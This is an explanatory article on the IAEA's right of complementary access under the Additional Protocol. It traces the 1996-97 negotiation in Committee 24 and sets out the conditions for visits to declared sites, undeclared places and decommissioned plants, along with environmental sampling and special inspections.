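# Complementary access: the rights and procedure of IAEA visits under the Additional Protocol

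## What complementary access is and why it was created

Complementary access is the right of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) to visit places in a state that its inspectors do not routinely enter, to check that the state is not hiding nuclear material or activities. The IAEA verifies that states use nuclear material peacefully. Its staff, the Secretariat, choose, request and carry out the visits under a Director General. A Board of Governors, made up of member states, oversees the staff and can find a state in non-compliance.

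The right comes from a treaty called an Additional Protocol, which a state concludes with the Agency to supplement its older and narrower comprehensive safeguards agreement. ("Safeguards" is the IAEA's word for verification as a whole.) Each treaty follows a model text that the Agency published as an information circular (INFCIRC/153 of 1972 for the safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/540 of 1997 for the Protocol). Articles 4 to 9 of the Protocol contain the rules on access, and Article 10 contains the rules on reporting back to the state. Many of those rules look odd unless the reader knows what inspectors could do before 1997.

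### What inspectors verify under a comprehensive safeguards agreement

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA verification of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A committee of IAEA member states worked out the model agreement for this verification between June 1970 and March 1971. Paragraph 28, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), gives the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or to unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

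The method is essentially bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear plants into accounting areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and reports the totals. Inspectors check the reports against the records, and the records against their own measurements. Seals and cameras help them detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The Agency then states how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is.

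Places that hold nuclear material are classed as either facilities or locations outside facilities. A facility is a reactor, a plant that converts, enriches, reprocesses or makes fuel from nuclear material, a separate store, or any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram". A location outside facilities customarily uses one effective kilogram or less; a university laboratory is typical. The effective kilogram is a weight adjusted for how useful the material would be in a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kilograms of uranium at 20% enrichment count as one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2²).

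The agreement distinguishes three kinds of inspection:

- In an ad hoc inspection, inspectors check the state's first report of its nuclear material, any changes since then, and material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived.
- In a routine inspection, they check that the state's reports match its records and that the material is where the records place it, in the right amount and composition.
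- The Agency may make a special inspection if it considers that the information it has, including the state's own explanations, is not enough for it to do its job. Access to additional places then needs the state's agreement, and a dispute goes to the Board or to arbitration.

Inspectors also carry out design information verification, visiting a facility to check that the building matches the plans the state has submitted. The agreement treats these visits separately from inspections.

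On a routine inspection, paragraph 76 limits inspectors to the records and to "strategic points", which are locations in a plant selected when the Agency examines its design. Together, these points yield the information necessary and sufficient to follow the material through the plant. The Agency and the state list them in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed working rules that accompany the agreement, which the two sides can change without amending the agreement itself.

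Governments settled for so little partly because they assumed that getting hold of nuclear material was the main hurdle to a bomb, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy. The negotiators therefore concentrated on tracking material. They also disagreed about how intrusive inspectors should be, and the text was a compromise. Its paragraphs 4 and 8 require the Agency to avoid hampering a state's economic development and to ask only for the minimum information it needs.

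The arrangement is sensible as long as the state has declared all its nuclear material, because inspectors who watch the points through which that material flows then have no reason to look elsewhere. But inspectors who stay at those points are unlikely to discover undeclared material. In safeguards, a declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Before 1991 the Agency put nearly all its effort into checking correctness.

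### Iraq, and the negotiation that followed

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited it regularly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the Agency far wider powers there, and its teams uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme.

Some of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work took place at the Al Tuwaitha research centre, a site inspectors were already visiting. Iraq had declared three facilities there: two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. In other buildings, which inspectors had never visited, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium from secretly irradiated uranium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, and run equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation, which enriches uranium using large magnets. Iraq also had larger undeclared plants elsewhere in the country.

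One of these was Al Tarmiya, an electromagnetic enrichment plant that at least one member state had suspected before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the Agency could have done much with the tip had it arrived a year earlier. Inspectors had no routine right to visit undeclared places, and special inspections had come to be seen as confrontational, so the Director General would have needed much stronger evidence to seek one.

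The text of the agreement was only part of the problem. For example, the Agency already had the right to re-check a facility's design throughout its life, but rarely used it. Some fixes therefore needed no new treaty. In 1992 the Board made an important one by changing the rules on design information. Until then, a state had to send the plans of a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, by which time it could have nearly finished building. Iraq had kept well within that rule on several large plants.

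In 1993 the Secretariat gathered the remaining ideas into Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years it was supposed to take. It was meant to finish in time for the 1995 NPT conference but took longer. Lawyers separated the proposals the Agency could carry out under its existing powers from those for which states would have to grant "complementary legal authority", and the Secretariat ran field trials. In 1996 the Director General sent the Board a draft protocol covering the second group. The second volume of the same history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), follows that draft through Committee 24, the 24th committee the Board had created, which was open to all IAEA member states. The committee worked from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the model text in May 1997.

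Agreement came quickly for a treaty that lets foreign officials into private factories, but the Secretariat had to make concessions to get it. The Secretariat had once wanted states to report both imports and exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and had wanted to verify them. The final text requires states to report exports, without systematic verification, and the lists leave out dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones.

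### What a state declares

Under an Additional Protocol, a state gives the Agency much more information than before in its Article 2 declaration. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, and the state must update it every year. Much of the information covers the kinds of things the Agency had missed in Iraq.

| What escaped the IAEA in Iraq | What a state now declares under Article 2 |
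|---|---|
| Secret work in other buildings at Al Tuwaitha | Every building on a site, with its use and, where not apparent, its contents |
| More than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate produced at home | Uranium mines and concentration plants |
| Manufacture of parts for enrichment machines | The scale of listed manufacturing activities |
| Development work that involved no nuclear material | Research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even without nuclear material |
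| Research with small amounts of material exempt from safeguards | Where exempted material is, how much there is and what it is for |
| Purchases of specialised equipment abroad | Exports of listed equipment, which the exporting state reports |

Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but it had no duty to report several items in the left-hand column. Factories that made centrifuge parts, for example, contained no nuclear material, so the old agreement did not cover them.

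Under the Protocol, a "site" is the area that the state marks out around a facility or a location outside facilities. Article 18 requires the state to include certain services on the same ground, such as waste stores and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive objects). A building can therefore be on a site even if it has never held any nuclear material. Had Iraq been bound by these rules, its unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha would have been open to inspectors.

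### Why the Protocol speaks of "access"

Under Article 1 of the Protocol, the provisions of the safeguards agreement also apply to the Protocol so far as they are relevant and compatible. If the two conflict, the Protocol prevails. Inspectors on a complementary access visit therefore keep the legal immunities they have on a routine inspection, and the agreement's procedure for settling disputes remains available.

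The Protocol uses "access" for the new visits and keeps "inspection" for visits under the older agreement, even though the same inspectors may make both on the same day. Inspections have a fixed list of purposes and their own notice periods. Routine inspections are also limited to strategic points and have a ceiling on effort, which for a reactor is one sixth of a person-year annually. If complementary access counted as a kind of inspection, a state could argue that the Agency had used up its allowance, or that inspectors must stop at the strategic points. The conflict rule in Article 1 would probably defeat such an argument, but a separate name makes it harder to raise.

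### Which states have accepted it

No state has to conclude an Additional Protocol. In a 2023 resolution quoted by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, called concluding one the "sovereign decision" of any state. Russia supports universal adoption but rejects making it compulsory. The EU (2026) regards the Protocol and the comprehensive safeguards agreement together as the current verification standard under the NPT. One objection is that the nuclear-weapon states have not met their own disarmament obligations and so are in no position to ask others for more.

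A state can choose whether to accept the Protocol until it enters into force. After that, the Protocol binds the state like any other treaty, and the Director General can implement it on its terms without the state consenting to the obligation again. Entry into force can take a long time. The Board approved Algeria's Protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list for the end of 2024, still showed no date of entry into force.

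By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols, up from 90 in March 2009. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, which would bring the total to 146. Six of these states, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT and India, have Protocols that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021) describes as significantly different from the model. The United States accepted all the measures in the model text, while China and Russia accepted only those that help the Agency verify states without nuclear weapons.

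According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, a total that covers every kind of visit, not only complementary access.

### The steps of a visit

1. The Secretariat picks a place and identifies a reason that the Protocol recognises for going there.
2. If the reason is a question about the state's declaration, or an inconsistency in it, the Agency normally gives the state a chance to clear it up first.
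3. The Agency gives the state written notice, with the reasons for the visit and the activities it plans.
4. The state arranges entry, including to private premises, and may ask for measures to protect sensitive information.
5. Inspectors carry out the activities that the Protocol allows at that type of place, with state officials alongside if the state wishes.
6. The Agency informs the state of what it did and, later, of the results and its conclusions.
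7. If the state has refused entry, or the Agency's doubts remain, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

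## The purposes that justify a visit to a declared place

The Secretariat may request complementary access only for one of the three purposes listed in Article 4.a of the Protocol, and Article 5 ties each purpose to certain kinds of place. The purpose and the kind of place together determine whether the Agency must have a doubt about the state's declaration before it requests access, and whether the state may offer an alternative to entry.

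### Which purpose goes with which place

Inspectors may visit any place on a site "on a selective basis" to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same purpose covers declared places off the site that hold nuclear material or ore outside the ordinary accounting system:

- uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore
- stocks of source material (uranium or thorium) not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, typically above 10 metric tons of uranium or 20 of thorium at one location
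- material that the Agency has exempted from safeguards
- waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, on which safeguards have ended

At none of these places does the Agency need a reason to think that the declaration is wrong.

Inspectors may visit declared places that hold no nuclear material, such as a laboratory studying enrichment methods or a factory making parts listed in the Protocol's Annex I, only to resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency relating to it. The same rule applies where a state has confirmed, at the Agency's request, that it imported listed equipment. It also applies to premises outside a site if the Agency thinks their work may be connected with that site.

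The third purpose is to confirm that a plant is decommissioned. A closed-down plant, where the operator has removed the nuclear material but not the equipment, still counts as a site, so inspectors can visit it selectively. A plant is decommissioned once the operator has removed or disabled the structures and equipment essential to its use, so that nobody can handle, process or store nuclear material there. It is then no longer a site in its own right. If inspectors had no separate right to return, a state could declare a plant decommissioned and later refit it out of their sight. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) therefore describes these visits as confirming the *continued* status of the plant.

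| Place | Purpose of the visit | The state's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site (Article 5.a.i) | Assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, selectively | Give access |
| Mines, concentration plants, and declared source, exempted or waste material (5.a.ii) | The same | Give access |
| Decommissioned facilities and locations outside facilities (5.a.iii) | Confirm the decommissioned status | Give access |
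| Declared research, manufacturing and import locations off a site (5.b) | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Give access or, if unable, make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means, without delay |
| Any other place the state offers (Article 8) | None prescribed | None: the state volunteers |

The numbering follows the model text, which states keep to closely. For example, the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), an unofficial text of the Protocol that 13 EU states signed together, differs here mainly in adding the European Atomic Energy Community as a party.

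Under Article 8, a state may offer access to places the Agency has no right to enter, or ask the Agency to carry out checks at a particular place, and the Agency must then make every reasonable effort to respond without delay. A government could use this to refute press reports about a suspicious building. However, the state chooses the timing, so finding nothing on such a visit is weaker evidence than finding nothing on a visit initiated by the Secretariat.

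### How the negotiators split the purposes

The Secretariat's drafts listed the places that inspectors could enter, but stated the purpose of access only for decommissioned plants and for undeclared places where inspectors would take environmental samples. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the purpose of access was among the most fundamental issues in the negotiation.

In December 1995, several states without nuclear weapons began arguing at the Board that inspectors should come only to settle a question or inconsistency. Egypt repeated the proposal in June 1996, and Japan and Brazil took it up when Committee 24 met in July. Argentina and Belgium proposed a narrower rule, under which the question would have to concern a possible undeclared activity involving nuclear material, and a visit could follow only if consultations had failed to answer it. Cuba joined this group in October.

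These governments worried about their private sectors. Under the older agreement, inspectors mostly went to agreed points in nuclear plants that the state already regulated. Under the Protocol they might visit ordinary engineering firms, and some governments doubted that their constitutions would allow it. Broader purposes could mean more of these visits. There was also a commercial grievance. Hirsch (2004) recounts in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain all had large civil nuclear industries and resisted American efforts to strengthen a text that would not bind the United States. President Clinton eased this grievance by promising to apply the new measures at home as fully as American obligations under the NPT allowed.

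Australia led the reply, supported by Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark, arguing that inspectors also had to confirm that a state's declared programme was consistent with the nuclear material it held or could produce. The Secretariat had argued in the paper accompanying its draft that a state could hide nuclear work beside a declared plant to use the plant's services, so access to sites had to be wide enough to rule that out.

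Iraq had hidden nuclear work on its declared site at Tuwaitha, and the case shows why a rule that allowed visits only to resolve questions would have been too weak. A state that wants to hide a laboratory on a declared site can describe the building as a workshop, and this false description need not conflict with anything else the Agency knows. If inspectors had to find an inconsistency first, they might wait years to visit the building.

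Germany suggested a compromise in October 1996. It agreed that access should not be limited to questions and inconsistencies, but wanted the Agency to give its reasons and to refrain from checking declarations systematically. Nigeria and the United Kingdom also accepted that the article should state a purpose. The chairman's next draft then divided the purposes by type of place. Where the state had indicated that nuclear material was present, the Agency could verify the declaration to assure the absence of undeclared work. Elsewhere it could do so only to resolve a question or inconsistency.

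At the January 1997 session, Belgium proposed that the article begin by calling clarification the purpose of access. The United States answered that the Agency needed largely unrestricted rights at nuclear sites, and that it would be "fighting the last war" if it could not deal with undeclared sites as well. Greece, Australia, Spain and the United Kingdom agreed that inspectors should be able to enter buildings on a site even when no question was outstanding. By the middle of the session the chairman had merged his own wording with a German text, and the Board approved the result almost word for word in May.

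Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the split won broad acceptance because governments generally already regulated sites and other places with nuclear material, whereas the remaining places were mostly private. The split gave each side what it cared about most. An odd result is that inspectors can enter a shed next to a research reactor more easily than a centrifuge-parts factory whose paperwork is in order.

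### What "selective" means

Article 4.a begins by barring the Agency from "mechanistically or systematically" seeking to verify the information in a state's declaration. Neither the Protocol nor its negotiating record defines either term, and some delegations could not see how the two terms differed.

The complaint behind the phrase is clearer. Under the older agreement the Agency must reach a technical conclusion for each accounting area, usually every year, and many states thought the Secretariat did this by rote, without asking whether a given check was worth making. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that complementary access should not resemble this accounting, in which inspectors seek a statistically sound result for every balance.

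The word "mechanistically" also appears in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on the Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a report by the Director General to the Board. There it describes inspectors working through the Safeguards Criteria, a list of checks that the Agency drew up in the 1980s for each type of facility. Under the Criteria, inspections are frequent enough to detect a sudden diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Article 4.a excludes a comparable rule for complementary access, such as a visit to every declared building once every five years. It does not, on any natural reading, stop the Secretariat from returning to one building several times, or from checking it thoroughly, if there is a reason to.

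The Secretariat did not regard the restriction as much of a loss. Its staff told the committee that the new declarations would be largely qualitative, so inspectors could not verify them as they verify accounts. The volume of Additional Protocol declarations, about 2,100 a year by 2014, also suggests that the loss was small. The preamble adds a general requirement that the Agency keep the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum consistent with making safeguards more effective and efficient.

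Germany proposed that the Agency verify sites "on a selective basis, such as random sampling". The United States objected that a random choice is the opposite of a selective one, and the committee kept "selective" but dropped the example. If a site has 40 buildings and inspectors can visit five a year, drawing lots gives each building a one-in-eight chance of a visit that year, and the canteen is as likely to be chosen as a workshop with unexplained shielding. Selecting buildings lets inspectors go straight to the workshop. But a state cannot easily complain that a lottery is biased, or predict which buildings will be chosen.

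The committee did not settle who would make the selection, so the task falls to the Secretariat. During the negotiation, its staff gave only two hints about how they would choose. They said the Agency would ask for access if an inspector saw something he or she did not understand, and that, to save money, visits to other parts of a site would normally accompany routine inspections. The IAEA's 2016 guidance confirms that inspectors often combine the two. The older agreement calls for the Agency to concentrate routine inspections on material from which a state could readily make weapons, so visits to other buildings will tend to cluster around the plants that hold it.

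The Secretariat has since developed a more formal method, called acquisition path analysis. For each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, its analysts can set out the technically plausible routes to weapons material and decide what the Agency would need to detect along each. One route in the 2014 report runs from spent fuel through reprocessing to plutonium metal. The Agency would want to detect several activities along it, including secret reprocessing in the hot cell of a declared research reactor and secret conversion of plutonium to metal anywhere in the state. The measures the report lists include inspections, the study of open sources and, where a Protocol is in force, complementary access. The Agency then sets out particular activities to meet these aims in an annual plan. It expresses its effort at declared plants as a probability of detecting a diversion in time, but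 it has no such figure for undeclared activities and sets the level of effort for them in more general terms.

The Agency needs little justification to visit a building on a site. Suppose a state declares a research centre with one reactor and thirty other buildings, and describes one of them as a store for spare parts. Inspectors at the reactor notice that the store has new and rather elaborate ventilation. The Secretariat may ask to see inside to assure itself that there is no undeclared material or activity there. It need not allege that the description is false. The state may ask for measures to protect sensitive information, but Article 5.a does not let it offer an alternative to access.

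Inspectors may also use a visit to a site to resolve any questions that arise there. The Secretariat told the committee that this was implicit in assuring the absence of undeclared work.

### What counts as a question or inconsistency

Access to declared laboratories, factories and import locations off the site depends on whether a question or inconsistency exists. The committee tried to define both terms and failed. Article 4.a requires only that the question concern the correctness and completeness of the declaration, or that the inconsistency relate to the information in it. In ordinary usage, an inconsistency is a conflict between the declaration and some other fact, while a question can be just a gap the Agency cannot explain.

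Some states tried to remove the word "completeness". If they had succeeded, the Agency could have asked whether a declared factory was doing what the state had described, but it would have had a weak basis for asking whether the state had failed to declare another one.

The Secretariat decides whether there is a question, although it should consult the state as far as is practical. Brazil wanted to allow a visit only for a "significant inconsistency". The committee did not want inspectors to chase trivial discrepancies, but it refused because a reluctant state could have conceded an inconsistency, denied that it was significant, and kept inspectors out while the argument continued.

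The doubt must be about the declaration, but Article 4.a does not restrict what information may raise it. Outside information is hard to avoid when the question is whether a declaration is complete, because the declaration will not show what the state left out. According to the IAEA's 2014 report, staff compare one state's account of joint research with its partner's, and reported stocks of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, where machines may contain the metal as shielding. They also read scientific journals, patents and trade data, and buy satellite images from about 20 commercial suppliers.

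If a journal article describes experiments on converting uranium, for example, IAEA staff first judge whether the source is credible, whether the results make technical sense and whether the work used nuclear material. They may then write to the state for an explanation, carry out an inspection or seek complementary access. If the article has no bearing on safeguards, they take no further action.

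Information from third parties is more contentious. It includes reports of refused exports and intelligence that one government passes on about another. The Agency describes it as a very small part of what it holds, and admits that some of it has lacked credibility while some has proved accurate. The Agency always approaches the state concerned first, and most cases end with the concern resolved. A rule against using such information would have spared states some false accusations, but it would also have deprived the Agency of the accurate reports.

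Suppose a company makes rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders inside a gas centrifuge, and the state declares an output of about 3,000 a year. The state's only declared enrichment plant needs perhaps 500 replacements a year, and the state has reported no exports. Everything in the declaration may be true, but the other 2,500 tubes a year are unaccounted for and could be going to an undeclared enrichment plant, which raises a question about the declaration's completeness.

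If a workshop's declared output does not match the plant's needs, the Secretariat would normally ask the state to explain the difference first. The state might point to a warehouse full of spare tubes or a mistake in the figures. If its answer is unconvincing, the Agency can request access to the workshop under Article 5.b. A state that is unable to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency in some other way. If the declared output matched the plant's needs and nothing else raised a doubt, the Agency would have no ground to visit.

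Different rules apply if the same workshop is inside the boundary of a nuclear plant. Article 18 treats buildings used for listed manufacturing as part of the site when they are co-located with a facility and provide or use its essential services, and Article 5.b excludes places on a site. The Agency could then visit selectively, even if it had no question about the tubes, and the state would have to let inspectors in.

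### Whether the Agency can single out a state

Because the Secretariat selects the places to visit, it can in effect also select states. It could send inspectors repeatedly to one country and hardly at all to its neighbour, and Article 4.a contains no quota or formula by which the first country could prove unfair treatment. Random selection would have met this objection, at least among sites of the same kind, but the committee had rejected that method.

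The Secretariat answered in 1996 that it had shown no tendency to abuse its rights, and that the Board could check it if it ever did. The Board can cut the safeguards budget or give the Director General direct orders, but it is better placed to stop a pattern of abuse than to help a state that objects to one visit next week. That state would have to persuade other governments, some of which may have supplied the information behind the visit.

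The Secretariat's internal rules probably do more from day to day. After member states questioned its methods at the Board in September 2013, the Director General set out an exhaustive list of six factors that it may use to adapt safeguards to a state:

1. the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the Agency has reached about the state
2. the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
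3. the technical capabilities of its system for accounting for nuclear material
4. whether the Agency can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
5. how the state and the Agency cooperate
6. the Agency's past experience in the state

Political considerations are excluded. A separate group of staff evaluates each state, and a departmental committee reviews its reports.

These rules do not produce equal treatment, and the Agency does not claim that they should. It commits to applying the same procedures to all states with the same type of agreement, which can still lead to very different numbers of visits. In 2014, 54 states had both agreements in force but were still waiting for the Agency to conclude that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. They held about 2% of the material under safeguards and took up some 8% of the safeguards budget.

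A sceptical government has reason to want more than this. The Secretariat both wrote the rules and applies them. The Agency consults each state about the plan for that state, but the plans are internal documents, so a state cannot compare its plan with a rival's. Third-party information creates a further imbalance, because governments have more reason to report on their adversaries than on their friends. No review committee can remove this imbalance, since careful checking can weed out false reports but cannot supply missing ones about states that nobody wants to accuse.

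The division of purposes gives private premises some protection. To enter a declared factory or laboratory outside a site, the Secretariat must be able to identify a doubt about the state's own declaration, and another government's hostility does not count as one.

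## Access to places the state has not declared

A state that builds a secret enrichment plant will probably leave it out of its declaration and put it well away from its declared sites. Inspectors could not enter it under the rights described so far. Under Article 5.c of the Protocol, the Agency may name any other location in the state, and the state must give inspectors access for location-specific environmental sampling. Inspectors collect swipes, soil, water, plants or air at the location and in its immediate vicinity, and laboratories test the samples for traces of nuclear work.

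"Any" has its ordinary meaning. As Rosenthal and colleagues point out, the right extends to places with no nuclear or even commercial activity, so a barn or a private house could qualify. But the Agency must have a question about the state's declaration or have found an inconsistency in it, as it must for a declared factory outside a site. On the first visit, inspectors may only take samples.

The Secretariat's drafts had allowed sampling anywhere in the state. South Korea proposed a much narrower rule, under which the Agency could ask to sample an undeclared place only if the question arose from the state's own submissions and from complementary access. Neither is likely to reveal a secret plant. The Secretariat objected that the rule would exclude open sources, and no other state supported the proposal.

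### Samples first, looking around later

Article 6.d lays down an order of work for these visits:

1. Inspectors collect environmental samples.
2. Laboratories analyse them, and the Agency considers whether the results resolve the question.
3. If they do not, inspectors may look around the location and use radiation detectors and measuring devices there.
4. Inspectors may use any other technique only if the state agrees.

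At a declared factory outside a site, by contrast, inspectors may look around, take samples, use detectors and read production and shipping records on the first day. Inspectors therefore start with the fewest powers at undeclared places, which they know least about. The rule on new techniques is also stricter at undeclared places, where the state can veto them. Elsewhere the Agency can introduce a new technique without the state's consent, after the Board has agreed to it and the Agency has consulted the state. Germany proposed this difference in January 1997, and Committee 24 adopted it.

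The Protocol does not specify who judges whether the results have resolved the question. Presumably the Secretariat does, since it also decides whether there is a question. If the Agency suspects that someone has processed uranium in a building, well-taken samples with no unusual uranium in them largely answer the question. If it suspects that a workshop is assembling centrifuges, clean samples mean very little, because new centrifuges have never held uranium, and the Agency will nearly always need to come back and look.

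The delay between the two visits can be long. The Protocol sets no deadline for the laboratory work, which usually takes weeks or months. In September 2018, for example, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Iran was then applying its Additional Protocol provisionally. Inspectors took samples at the warehouse in February 2019, and in November the Director General reported to the Board that the Agency had found particles of processed natural uranium at an undeclared location. The analysis took less than those nine months, since part of the time went on exchanges with Iran.

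A state with something to hide can use such a gap to empty the building. It can take away centrifuges, drums and documents by lorry, but uranium particles are hard to clean up completely, so samples can still show what was handled there months earlier. Inspectors who take swipe samples inside a building will see what is in front of them, but at that stage they have no right to search it.

This order can be bypassed in two ways. First, a state may invite inspectors to do more, because Article 8 lets it offer access beyond what the Protocol requires. A government with nothing to hide may well prefer one thorough visit to two partial ones. Second, if the Agency thinks premises may be connected with a nuclear site, it can ask the state under Article 2.b to describe the activities there. Once the state has done so, the premises fall under Article 5.b, and inspectors may look around immediately.

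### When a state is "unable" to give access

A state has an unqualified duty to let inspectors into its sites, but a weaker duty for places it has not declared. If it is "unable" to provide access to an undeclared place, it must make "every reasonable effort" to meet the Agency's needs promptly at "adjacent locations" or "through other means". The same rule applies to declared factories and laboratories outside a site, except that it does not mention adjacent locations.

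An adjacent location might be the road or field beside a fence, where dust from a ventilation duct would settle. The Protocol does not define "other means", which could include purchase records, a conversation with the owner, or samples that someone else takes while the inspectors watch. How well a substitute works depends on what the inspectors suspect. A plant that handles uranium as gas or powder tends to release particles outdoors, whereas sealed drums in a warehouse may release none.

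The qualification came from governments' worries about private property. In most states, people can expect less privacy the more the government regulates what they do. Germany and others argued that outside the nuclear industry, health, safety and environmental rules did not always let a government guarantee entry, and Committee 24 accepted this.

The Secretariat anticipated that a state's constitution might limit access. Its first draft of the Protocol would have required a state to give "the greatest degree of access" to most places without nuclear material, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. The next two drafts added that a state unable to give access because of those obligations had to satisfy the Agency in some other way.

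At the committee's October 1996 meetings, Australia opposed a constitutional exception. It argued that treaty obligations prevail over domestic law, and that a state cannot join a treaty and then cite domestic circumstances to avoid its duties. The Netherlands, the United States, France, Turkey, New Zealand and Greece agreed. Germany answered that every article had to protect the rights of individuals, particularly constitutional rights. Spain, with Japan's support, conceded that international law came first but found the draft unacceptable because parts of it conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. It wanted a strict rule for installations under state control and a "best efforts" rule for the rest.

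The two sides were partly answering different questions. Australia's principle settles who is at fault when a state breaks a treaty, but it does not get an inspector into a site if a court has forbidden entry. Germany and Spain were worried about promising access that their own courts might block.

The United Kingdom suggested the compromise. It noted that INFCIRC/153 did not mention constitutions and thought a duty to make "every reasonable effort" would meet the concerns. By then the Secretariat also wanted to drop the constitutional wording. It pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to offer alternatives.

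In January 1997 Germany tried again, proposing a constitutional clause that would have covered all access, including access to nuclear sites. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported it, while 17 states and the Secretariat opposed it. The chairman dropped the clause later that month, citing progress on the preamble, which now requires the Agency to take into account the need to respect "the rights of individuals". The committee also rejected an Egyptian paragraph on constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty", whose opponents argued that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty.

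The committee still had to decide how strong the substitute duty should be. The chairman's draft required states to take "all possible measures", which Australia preferred. Germany proposed "every reasonable effort". The United States, Greece, the Netherlands and Austria accepted this because they considered that the phrase carries considerable legal weight. In his summary, the chairman said the committee recognised it as a serious obligation.

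Mexico had objected to the phrase "every reasonable effort" in the provision on private research, calling it imprecise and likely to create loopholes. The criticism applies at least as well to access. The Protocol does not define "unable" or name anyone to decide whether a state is. Under the Secretariat's second and third drafts, only constitutional obligations could excuse a state. The committee removed that limit when it removed the references to constitutions, so a government can now try other explanations, such as a missing statute or an owner it cannot trace. A state that tries hard and fails has also arguably met its obligation, even though the Agency's question remains unanswered.

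The negotiating record narrows the loophole. Being unable to give access is different from being unwilling, so a government that could give access but prefers not to is in breach. The Secretariat also reminded the committee that a state undertakes to bring its law into line with an agreement and cannot use that law to excuse non-compliance. A government that has had the Protocol in force for ten years without passing a law on entry would therefore have a weak case. A government must also direct its effort at what the Agency requires, which may differ from what the government finds convenient to offer. I think the critics are right about delay, though, because a determined government could probably use the loophole to gain several weeks before anyone could show that it was acting in bad faith.

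### Sampling over a wide area

The access described so far assumes that the Agency already suspects a particular place. Wide-area environmental sampling, under Article 9, would let it look for a secret plant without a lead. Inspectors would collect samples at locations across a region and draw conclusions about the whole region. The conditions in Article 4 apply only to access under Article 5, so the Agency would not need a question or inconsistency to resolve. If a state cannot give access to a chosen location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency at alternative locations.

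The Agency cannot use this right until the Board has approved both the technique and the procedures for it, and the Agency has consulted the state. In January 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues still referred to a "future proposal" for wide-area sampling, and the Board does not appear to have approved one since.

Several governments had doubts during the negotiation. China thought that nobody had shown the method to be feasible or effective, and raised questions of security, confidentiality and cost. Mexico called the proposal excessive. European states wondered how useful it would be where borders are close together, rivers run through several countries and neighbours have very different amounts of nuclear industry, since a trace of uranium in a river does not show which country it came from.

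Germany's proposal kept wide-area environmental sampling in the Protocol by putting it in a separate article and making it depend on the Board's approval. Belgium questioned whether a binding treaty should contain a provision whose full implications were still unknown. The United States replied that legal texts often provide for future possibilities, and the Secretariat added that including the provision now would spare states from having to amend the Protocol if the technology improved. Some delegations wanted the article to require technical feasibility and cost-effectiveness. The committee left out these conditions, although the Board would presumably consider both.

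### Special inspections under the older agreement

Long before the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, the Agency could ask for access to undeclared places by requesting a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77 of INFCIRC/153. The Protocol did not replace this power, so a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol is subject to special inspections as well as complementary access.

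| | Article 5.c | Special inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | Information from the state that the Agency considers inadequate, or a special report from the state, for example of lost material |
| Place | Any location not covered elsewhere in Article 5 | Any additional location, in agreement with the state |
| What inspectors may do | Take samples; look around and use detectors only if the question remains | Everything an inspection allows, including reading records and measuring nuclear material |
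| If the state cannot or will not agree | Every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or by other means | Arbitration, or a call from the Board to act without delay if the matter is essential and urgent |

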